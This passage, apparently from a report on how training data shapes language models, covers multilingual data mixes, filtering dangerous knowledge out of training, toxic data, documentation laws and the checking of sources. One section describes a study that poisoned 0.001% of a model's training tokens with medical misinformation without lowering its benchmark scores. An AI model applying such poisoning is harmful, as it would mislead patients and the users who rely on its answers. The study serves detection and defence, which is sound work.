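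A second experiment separated the effect of a language's share of the training data from the effect of how much text there was in that language. With a fixed budget of 100 billion tokens, the models became worse at predicting other languages once English took up more than about 40%. When the researchers kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English, even 60% English did little harm. A model's skill in a language seems to depend more on how much text in that language it is trained on than on the language's share. The share can still matter on disputed questions, because pretraining rewards a model for matching the proportions in its corpus.

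Giving low-resource languages more weight in the training data can make a model worse at other languages, so developers have to choose which languages to favor. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports this tradeoff in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Raising the sampling temperature, which gives low-resource languages more weight, lowered the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) for one low-resource language from 3.55 to 3.22, but raised it for one high-resource language from 7.47 to 8.42. The developers cared more about the high-resource languages, so they decided not to give the low-resource ones extra weight.

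Average error can hide losses in individual languages. Dag and colleagues studied expanding a model from 50 languages to 200. With 1.92 times the computation, the average error for the original 50 returned to its earlier level, but 32 of them were still worse off. Bringing all 50 back took 2.32 times the computation. Extra capacity reduced the losses from expansion: going from 12 languages to 200, models with 32 "experts", parts of the network of which only one processes each token, lost 83% less than ordinary models. All of these models were small, with at most 590 million parameters active at once.

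### Adding regional text

Repeating a language's existing text cannot supply facts that nobody wrote in it, so one remedy is to add new material about a region. *Marco-MoE* (2026) used an AI system to generate multiple-choice questions about regional culture and mixed them into pretraining. Scores rose on tests of local knowledge, including Indonesian and Turkish ones. The tests are also multiple-choice, so practice with the format may explain some of the improvement.

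Adding regional data can also make a model worse. *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes attempts to adapt a vision-language model to Southeast Asia. Adding a dataset about the region's cuisine reduced performance by 42%, perhaps because it narrowed the model's focus to food at the expense of landmarks, history and clothing. With another dataset, the model scored 41.9% when the added questions were open-ended and 21.6% when they were multiple-choice.

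*MSQA* (2026), a test of cultural knowledge in several languages, recommends choosing text written by local people over translations. Its evidence is a comparison of models for French that differed in design as well as training data. It also found that web search did not consistently close gaps in models' cultural knowledge, so retrieval may not make up for a corpus that lacks local text.

Quality filters need local examples too. Sabolčec and colleagues compared two versions of their multilingual filter, one trained on about 100 languages and one trained only on English. Models with 8 billion parameters scored 61.6% on a cultural test with the multilingual version and 59.3% with the English-only version. The results for single countries are too uncertain to interpret. For France, the score fell from 64.3% to 57.1% after filtering, a drop that one more wrong answer in 14 would produce.

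Developers can label training data to avoid choosing one set of proportions for everybody. *MAPLE* (2026) attached information about each text's place of origin during training. A single model could then behave more like one trained only on a particular continent's text, without losing its breadth. If people in two countries describe the same event differently, such a model can learn both accounts and where each came from, whereas a model trained on an unlabelled mixture would favour whichever country published more.

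### Removing dangerous knowledge

Content filtering goes further than weighting, because developers use it to try to remove a subject from the training data entirely. They mostly filter out material that could help someone cause harm.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered training data so that language models would learn little that could help someone make a biological weapon. They had an AI model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on related biology, then removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8.42% of the main corpus. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and the unfiltered text.

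The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of the unwanted knowledge, and filtering did not lower their scores on tests of unrelated subjects and common sense. The models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on it. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

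Like the C4 blocklist, the word list removed harmless text, including a lot of science. For the last stage of pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues also tried having a classifier review the documents that the list had flagged. The share of documents removed fell from 9.36% to 4.96%, so the classifier judged nearly half of the flagged documents acceptable. They warn that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

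Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, examined how filtering out one subject affects a model's knowledge of related ones. They tried to remove knowledge of medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology. One method deleted whole documents, and the other hid only the medical words and passages from training. For the same loss of medical knowledge, the second method preserved more knowledge of biology.

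Token filtering was also more thorough than document filtering. After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical licensing questions, and its answers to common health questions were about ten times less likely to be correct. Its scores in other subjects did not noticeably fall.

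This is the clearest demonstration that a model can lack knowledge of a subject because its training corpus omits it. A filter that removes a subject by accident could have the same effect if it were equally thorough, but most such filters leave some text about the subject behind, and models can learn from very little. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from short quotations in English documents.

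A developer who wants to remove every trace of a subject has to accept removing more material that should have been kept. *DETER* (2026) tested a method that trains a model to unlearn medical text. Applying the method only to the medical words preserved more of the model's knowledge of biology but made it easier for the model to relearn medicine.

Filtering a model's training data does not stop it from using information it finds in a search. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues answered questions about dangerous biology well when given the relevant passage. This is a weakness in a model that anyone can download and connect to a search tool, but it could be useful to a company that controls access, because the company could let only trusted researchers' systems consult a restricted database.

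Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used content filtering on a far larger model in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks before releasing the model for download. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the gain between the two models.

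The timing of the removal may explain why it had so little effect. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. If so, Moonshot could remove hacking material from the later training but not from the data already used to train the base model.

### Why removing toxic text can backfire

Removing insults and slurs from training data may make a model harder to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on a constant amount of text from C4, with between 0% and 25% added from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then measured how toxic the models' writing was on a scale from 0 to 100.

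| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak adjustment of internal activity | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment, though the difference was small for some. Li and colleagues found that toxic and harmless text were easier to tell apart in this model's internal activity, so a correction could target toxicity with less effect on everything else. For most treatments, the benefit stopped growing or shrank once 4chan made up more than 10% to 15% of the training text.

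The models were small, the toxic text came from one forum, and an automated tool scored the results. Still, the experiment shows that developers should judge a filter by its effect on the finished system as well as on the pretrained model. The result is similar to the finding by Mohri and colleagues that large models can benefit from text that quality filters reject. Keeping more text could also preserve some of the dialect writing that such filters tend to remove.

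These results seem to conflict with the success of filtering out dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies. A model can be rude without any precise information, so removing rude text doesn't reliably prevent rudeness. Describing a laboratory procedure requires specific facts, which appear in a small number of documents.

False claims about the world seem more like knowledge in this respect. If a hoax appears in few documents, removing those documents may prevent a model from learning it. The earlier experiment with warning notices suggests that labelling the hoax as false would work less well. But a model that has never encountered a hoax might fail to recognise it when it appears in search results, which these experiments did not test.

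Adding false text to remove true knowledge did not work either. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model rewrite the dangerous documents with wrong facts, then trained the filtered models on the rewritten versions. The models' scores on the real facts often rose, perhaps because they learned enough vocabulary from the false documents to guess the answers.

### Datasheets and labels

Outsiders can examine such choices only if the developer records them. In 2018, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components. In it, the dataset's creators answer a list of questions about why they created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, which uses it suits, and who maintains it.

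In the example above, the most valuable datasheet entry would record that the collection began with 800 documents from A and 200 from B, and that a particular rule removed half of B's. A later user could then calculate the right weights. If the datasheet described only the remaining 820 documents, the user could not tell that any were missing.

No one can describe billions of web pages by hand, so some researchers have automated part of the work. Idahl and colleagues built models that label 18 properties of each document, including its commercial bias, its depth of reasoning, how quickly it will become outdated, and whether it contains personal information. They did this partly because a single quality score leaves out too much. For example, a legal analysis can contain careful reasoning but score poorly for educational value, and a useful tutorial can also be an advertisement.

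Published labels cover more than three billion documents from widely used corpora. Researchers could use them to check how much of a corpus's text about health has a commercial slant. The best model's labels scored 0.779 for agreement with those of Gemini 3 Pro, where 1 would be perfect. The score doesn't measure how often people would agree with either model. Labels on a finished corpus cover only the documents that passed filtering, so measuring a filter's bias also requires labels on the discarded pages.

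### Tracing an answer to its training text

Documentation describes a corpus as a whole, but a reader may want to know where a particular sentence in a model's answer came from. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which searches the training data of the institute's Olmo models for long passages that match an answer word for word and displays the matching documents within seconds. If a model gives a wrong date, a user can see whether the same wording appears in the training data, and on what kind of page.

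A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. The same sentence may appear on thousands of pages, and the model may have learned the claim from paraphrases that the search doesn't find. Influence functions instead estimate how a model's output would change if a particular training example had more or less weight. This comes closer to measuring cause, but it takes much more computation and gives only an approximation. In research that Rathi and Radford cite, the estimated influence of individual words varied greatly even within one document.

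Both techniques require access to the training data. Outsiders lack that access for most commercial models, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a model can complete distinctive phrases from Chinese state media.

### What the law makes visible

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. Companies have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. In the summary, they name large public datasets, list the most heavily crawled web domains (generally the top 10% by amount of content), and state whether they used licensed, user or AI-generated data.

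A reader could use such a list to see whether a developer collected much text from state media or from a particular encyclopedia. But the list leaves out the many small sites, and the template gives the amount of data only in broad ranges. The list also doesn't show how many times the developer trained the model on each page, so a site that supplied little text could look unimportant even if that text was repeated many times in training.

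The Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An ordinary chatbot does not automatically count as high-risk. The data for high-risk systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people on whom the company intends to use the system and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. These rules were originally due to start applying in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, for some systems until as late as August 2028.

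California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems released or substantially changed since 2022 and available to Californians. Developers must post a summary of the datasets they used, including the sources or owners, the period of collection, and whether the data include copyrighted, purchased, personal or AI-generated material. The summary must also describe any cleaning or processing of the data and its purpose. It need only be high-level, so a company can disclose that it filtered for quality without publishing the filter or the removal rates for different groups. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it would expose trade secrets.

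US federal policy on "unbiased" AI addresses models' outputs more than their training data. An executive order of July 2025 directed government agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking includes acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 directed agencies to request documents from sellers, such as descriptions of the model and its intended uses. These documents go to the agency, not necessarily to the public, and the policy does not require companies to publish their training data. An agency could therefore find that a model's answers favor one side without being able to tell whether the cause was the crawled web data, a filter or post-training.

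## Checking sources before an answer relies on them

Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, but they can usually open the pages that a chatbot cites. The chatbot's software could also check those pages before using them. This is called source validation, and it involves judging whether each source is reliable and independent. An AI system has only seconds to do this, far less than the days fact-checkers can spend on a single claim.

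### A procedure for one claim

Suppose a user asks whether the only hospital in her town is going to close, and a search returns five pages that say it is. A careful system would go through these steps:

1. Find out who publishes each page and where the claim first appeared. A news site may have taken it from another site, which took it from an employee's post.
2. Judge the original source's record, especially how often it has been right about similar subjects and whether it corrects its mistakes.
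3. Test whether the sources are independent. Identical sentences or quotations suggest copying. A shared mistake is even stronger evidence, like the "Commissioned on 1996" that Grokipedia repeated from Wikipedia.
4. Compare the claim with other kinds of evidence, such as the health authority's notices.
5. State the claim, attribute it to its source, or tell the user that the evidence is too weak.

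Chatbots often fail at the first step, as in the election audit that Novaknown reported, where they almost never identified partisan sites as such.

The last step depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should state the claim only if it is more than 80% likely to be true. At exactly 80%, the expected good (0.8 × 1) equals the expected harm (0.2 × 4).

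### Five copies of one report

Suppose hospital closures are rare enough that the claim starts with a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A report changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(report if true) / P(report if false)

If a source is three times as likely to publish a report when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds that the claim is true triple from 1:9 to 3:9, and the probability rises from 10% to 25%.

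A system that treats the five pages as independent reports triples the odds five times, which brings them to 243 to 9, or 96%. It then tells the user that her hospital is closing. But if four of the sites copied the first, they would have done so whether or not the claim was true. Their reports multiply the odds by 1, so the probability should still be 25%.

Editors who check a story before reprinting it add some evidence that it is true. If each of the four would reprint 60% of true stories and 50% of false ones, each reprint multiplies the odds that the story is true by 1.2, and together they raise the probability to 41%. An editor who checks the story and drops it provides evidence against it, but a search won't show this because there is no article to find.

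Language models tend to count copies of a claim as further evidence for it, as the earlier experiment with repeated tables showed. Schuster and colleagues tried telling the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let repetition influence them. This reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the models' original preferences. Combining a similar instruction with extra training worked better. The training covered only newspapers and individuals as sources, yet the model also improved on government agencies and social media accounts. The researchers warn against deleting repeated information without considering its source, since a second source may have confirmed the claim independently.

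### Giving sources different weights

In the example, the factor of three represents the source's record. A news agency that reports 60% of true closures and 2% of false rumours would multiply the odds by 30, raising the probability from 10% to 77%. A gossip site that reports 60% of true closures and 40% of false rumours would multiply them by only 1.5, raising the probability to 14%. It would take nine independent gossip sites to outweigh the agency.

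Real systems seldom have such figures, so a simpler method gives each retrieved document a credibility weight and adds up the weights behind each answer. This can still go wrong if the system doesn't group copies first. Five copies of a social media post, weighted 0.3 each, would add up to 1.5 and outweigh an official record weighted 0.9.

The language model can also weigh the sources itself. In 2024, Ruotong Pan and colleagues trained models to use credibility information supplied with the documents. Without such information, a model relies on its own assessment of a source, which may depend on how the question is asked. Schuster and colleagues compared the sources that models identified as more credible with the ones their answers followed when two tables disagreed. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the preference shown in the answers, but stronger,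 and in 38 it was the opposite.

### Ratings by people

NewsGuard's journalists score news sites from 0 to 100 on published criteria, such as whether a site repeatedly publishes false content, corrects its errors and discloses its owners. The company has offered these scores to AI developers since February 2023, for both training models and choosing sources, according to *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026).

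In May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension would show its scores next to the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. If ChatGPT cites the Russian state news agency TASS, for example, a subscriber sees a score of 15 and a warning to "proceed with maximum caution". The extension costs $4.95 a month and is not part of either chatbot. It shows the scores after the chatbot has chosen its sources and written the answer, so it can't improve the answer. NewsGuard reported no test of whether readers act on the warnings.

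The company presents the extension as a remedy for chatbots that repeat false claims. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots did so more than 28% of the time, but it tested them on ten false claims that were already spreading online. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how chatbots handle ordinary questions, or of how many of the mistakes a source rating would have prevented.

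Wikipedia's editors keep a free list of sources whose reliability they have often discussed, with categories from "generally reliable" to "blacklisted". Triedman and Mantzarlis note that it covers only 880 sites and that editors don't enforce it strictly. About 22% of English Wikipedia's articles cite at least one "generally unreliable" source, and 41% cite a "generally reliable" one. Nobody can tell how many bad citations the list prevents, because there is no version of Wikipedia without the list for comparison.

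### Ratings by language models

A language model can rate the credibility of thousands of news sites in the time a journalist needs to rate one. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, since updated with models from 2024), Yang and Menczer gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked them to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1. They compared the results with a combined rating from six sets of human judgements, including NewsGuard's.

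The models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with the human experts' ratings. The best model, GPT-4o, reached 0.55, and several newer models were no closer to the experts than the older GPT-3.5, which scored 0.50. The nine models probably learned from much of the same web text, so their agreement is partly another case of false independence. Checking a source with several models could therefore raise a system's confidence without improving its accuracy.

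Some of the mistakes were simple. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, which belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund.

All nine models also showed a liberal bias in their ratings of US outlets. Yang and Menczer measured each outlet's leaning by whether Democrats or Republicans shared it more on Twitter. Telling a model that it was a Democrat or a Republican shifted its ratings in favour of outlets on that side, so a system's instructions can change which sources it rates as credible. A model's measured bias also depends on whose judgement is the standard. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt therefore compared three models' ratings of 47 outlets with the views of both experts and different political camps in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*.

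Asking models to judge articles instead of web addresses may not avoid these problems. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) found patterns in the words that three models associated with credibility. If wording influences the rating, a hoaxer could raise it by writing like a reputable newspaper.

### Source labels in training

Developers can also record sources during training, so that a model has some way to connect a claim with its origin. The main example is the 2025 work by Gao and colleagues, described earlier, which placed web addresses before documents. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the test performance of an ordinary one after training on a third less text. Near the end of training, the researchers left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them.

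Gao and colleagues got better results on general-knowledge questions by adding an invented web address, factquizmaster.com, to the prompt. The model must have responded to what the name suggested, since the site didn't exist and had no track record. A label like this helps a model separate styles and subjects, but it doesn't show which sites are accurate.

In 2024, Khalifa and colleagues gave every training document an identifier and taught the model to name the document that supported its answer. They showed this was possible using invented biographies, where each fact had a known source. On the real web, the same fact may appear on thousands of pages, and naming one of them does not show that it is reliable.

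### Checking medical answers against a knowledge graph

A system can also check the claim itself, whoever made it. Alber and colleagues, from NYU Langone and other institutions, published a test of this in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. To show why such a check might be needed, they first replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. The altered model was more likely to give harmful answers, yet it did as well as an unaltered one on standard medical benchmarks.

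One study's checker extracts medical statements from an answer, such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes", and flags any that it can't match in a knowledge graph of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages in the study. Its F1 score of 85.7%, which accounts for both missed passages and false alarms, implies that about 80% of the passages it flagged were harmful. In ordinary use, where misinformation is rarer, a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms.

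The checker treats a statement missing from the graph as suspicious, even when the statement is new or nobody has entered it yet. A graph built from journals can also share their biases. It might correctly confirm that an antidepressant treats depression, but it would not show that published trials exaggerate the benefit.

### Whether ratings only move the bias

Any system that relies on ratings depends on the judgment of the people who made them. If several chatbots used the same ratings, a single unfair score could affect all of them, whereas the prejudices of millions of separate websites may partly cancel out.

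NewsGuard has drawn most of the criticism. Vazquez (2023), in *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets*, calculated that liberal outlets scored 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones. Sibarium objects that NewsGuard gives the Chinese state newspaper *China Daily* more than twice the score of Newsmax, a conservative US broadcaster. Walsh (2026), in *Free Speech is The Fight of Our Time*, describes a Newsmax documentary about NewsGuard's alleged bias against conservative media. Newsmax has an interest in discrediting a company that rates it poorly, and NewsGuard has an interest in defending a product it sells.

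A 25-point gap could mean that NewsGuard is unfair to conservative outlets, that the conservative outlets in the comparison published more false claims, or both. To find out, reviewers with different politics could check a random sample of articles for errors, with the outlets' names removed. If outlets with equal error rates still had different scores, the charge of bias would be much stronger.

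NewsGuard replies that its criteria are public and apolitical. Publishing the criteria lets critics see why an outlet lost points and dispute particular decisions, but it doesn't guarantee that raters apply the criteria evenly. The single score also combines honesty with other qualities, such as openness about ownership. A system that checks whether an outlet publishes falsehoods would do better to use that criterion separately.

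Agreement among raters is better evidence. Yang and Menczer report that Lin and colleagues, who compiled the six sets of human ratings, found them highly consistent. NewsGuard's scores are therefore unlikely to be one company's arbitrary judgment. But raters with similar training and politics could make the same mistake, so agreement between raters with opposing politics would be more convincing.

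Another approach is to rate claims instead of outlets. NewsGuard also sells data on more than 60,000 instances of false claims. Rating claims avoids rejecting a true article because of where it appeared, or accepting a false one because the outlet is usually right. However, raters still have to choose which claims to investigate, and a new claim has no rating when it starts to spread.

A chatbot could also show users where raters disagree, for example by displaying two organisations' scores and their reasons. This would expose a bias that an average score hides, though some users might follow the rater they already like. Schuster and colleagues argue that no ranking of sources is perfect for every context. They generally favour trusting institutions but point out that institutions can be captured by interest groups, and that members of marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than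 official sources. A system that always preferred the authorities would have told residents of Flint that their contaminated water was safe.

### NewsGuard and the US government

The dispute has also reached the courts. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, Andrew Ferguson, now chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused NewsGuard in November 2024 of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media. In May 2025, the FTC demanded records of its ratings, methods and communications going back to 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then sued in February 2026.

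In the complaint *NewsGuard v. FTC* (2026), FIRE, the free-speech group representing NewsGuard, argues that the FTC retaliated against the company for its perceived views. FIRE also objects to an FTC merger condition that stops two advertising companies, Omnicom and IPG, from using NewsGuard's ratings to decide where to place advertisements. The complaint cites a Supreme Court opinion that the government has no business correcting the balance of private expression.

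The FTC denies retaliation. Foretek (2026) reports in *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* that the agency defended its demand for records as part of an antitrust investigation into collusion in digital advertising. The agency dropped the demand in April 2026, saying that a settlement with three other advertising companies had made the records unnecessary. The R Street Institute welcomes the withdrawal in *A First Amendment Win* but notes that the restrictions on all the advertising companies remain.

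A federal judge refused to suspend the measures because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026) reports that the company argued on appeal that the FTC was restricting its speech by damaging its business. The appeal judges also questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

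The restrictions apply to advertising companies, not AI developers, but losing advertising customers could leave NewsGuard with less money to rate sites. The case is about the limits of government power, so even a final judgment would not establish whether the ratings are fair.

### Outlets that nobody has rated

NewsGuard's extension covers more than 13,000 sites. The company's wider database has over 35,000 sources, which it says account for at least 95% of engagement with online news and information. Popular sites attract most of that engagement, so a database can reach 95% and still omit many small outlets. These may include a village newspaper that is the only source on the village council.

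Models have the same gap. Only 41% of the sites in Yang and Menczer's study received a rating from all nine models, and models were less likely to rate less popular sites. Larger models more often responded that they lacked information, while smaller ones made more mistakes. The true gap is probably wider, because the study included only sites that human raters had assessed. Larger models often give no rating even to Bangladesh's leading news outlets.

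Excluding every unrated source can bias a system against local news. For example, if a system starts with 100 national and 100 local articles of equal accuracy, and ratings cover 90% of the national outlets but only 20% of the local ones, 90 national and 20 local articles remain. The local share falls from 50% to 18%. Accepting every unrated site is no better, because it would let in the Pravda network's newest addresses and partisan sites that pose as local newspapers.

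It is more accurate to treat an unrated site's record as unknown. Suppose the site is equally likely to be as careful as the news agency in the earlier example or as careless as the gossip site. Both report 60% of true closures, and on average they report 21% of false ones. The site's report multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.21, or about 2.9, and raises the probability that the hospital will close from 10% to 24%. That is too low to state the closure as fact, but the system could tell the user that an unrated local site has reported it and that the hospital could confirm the report.
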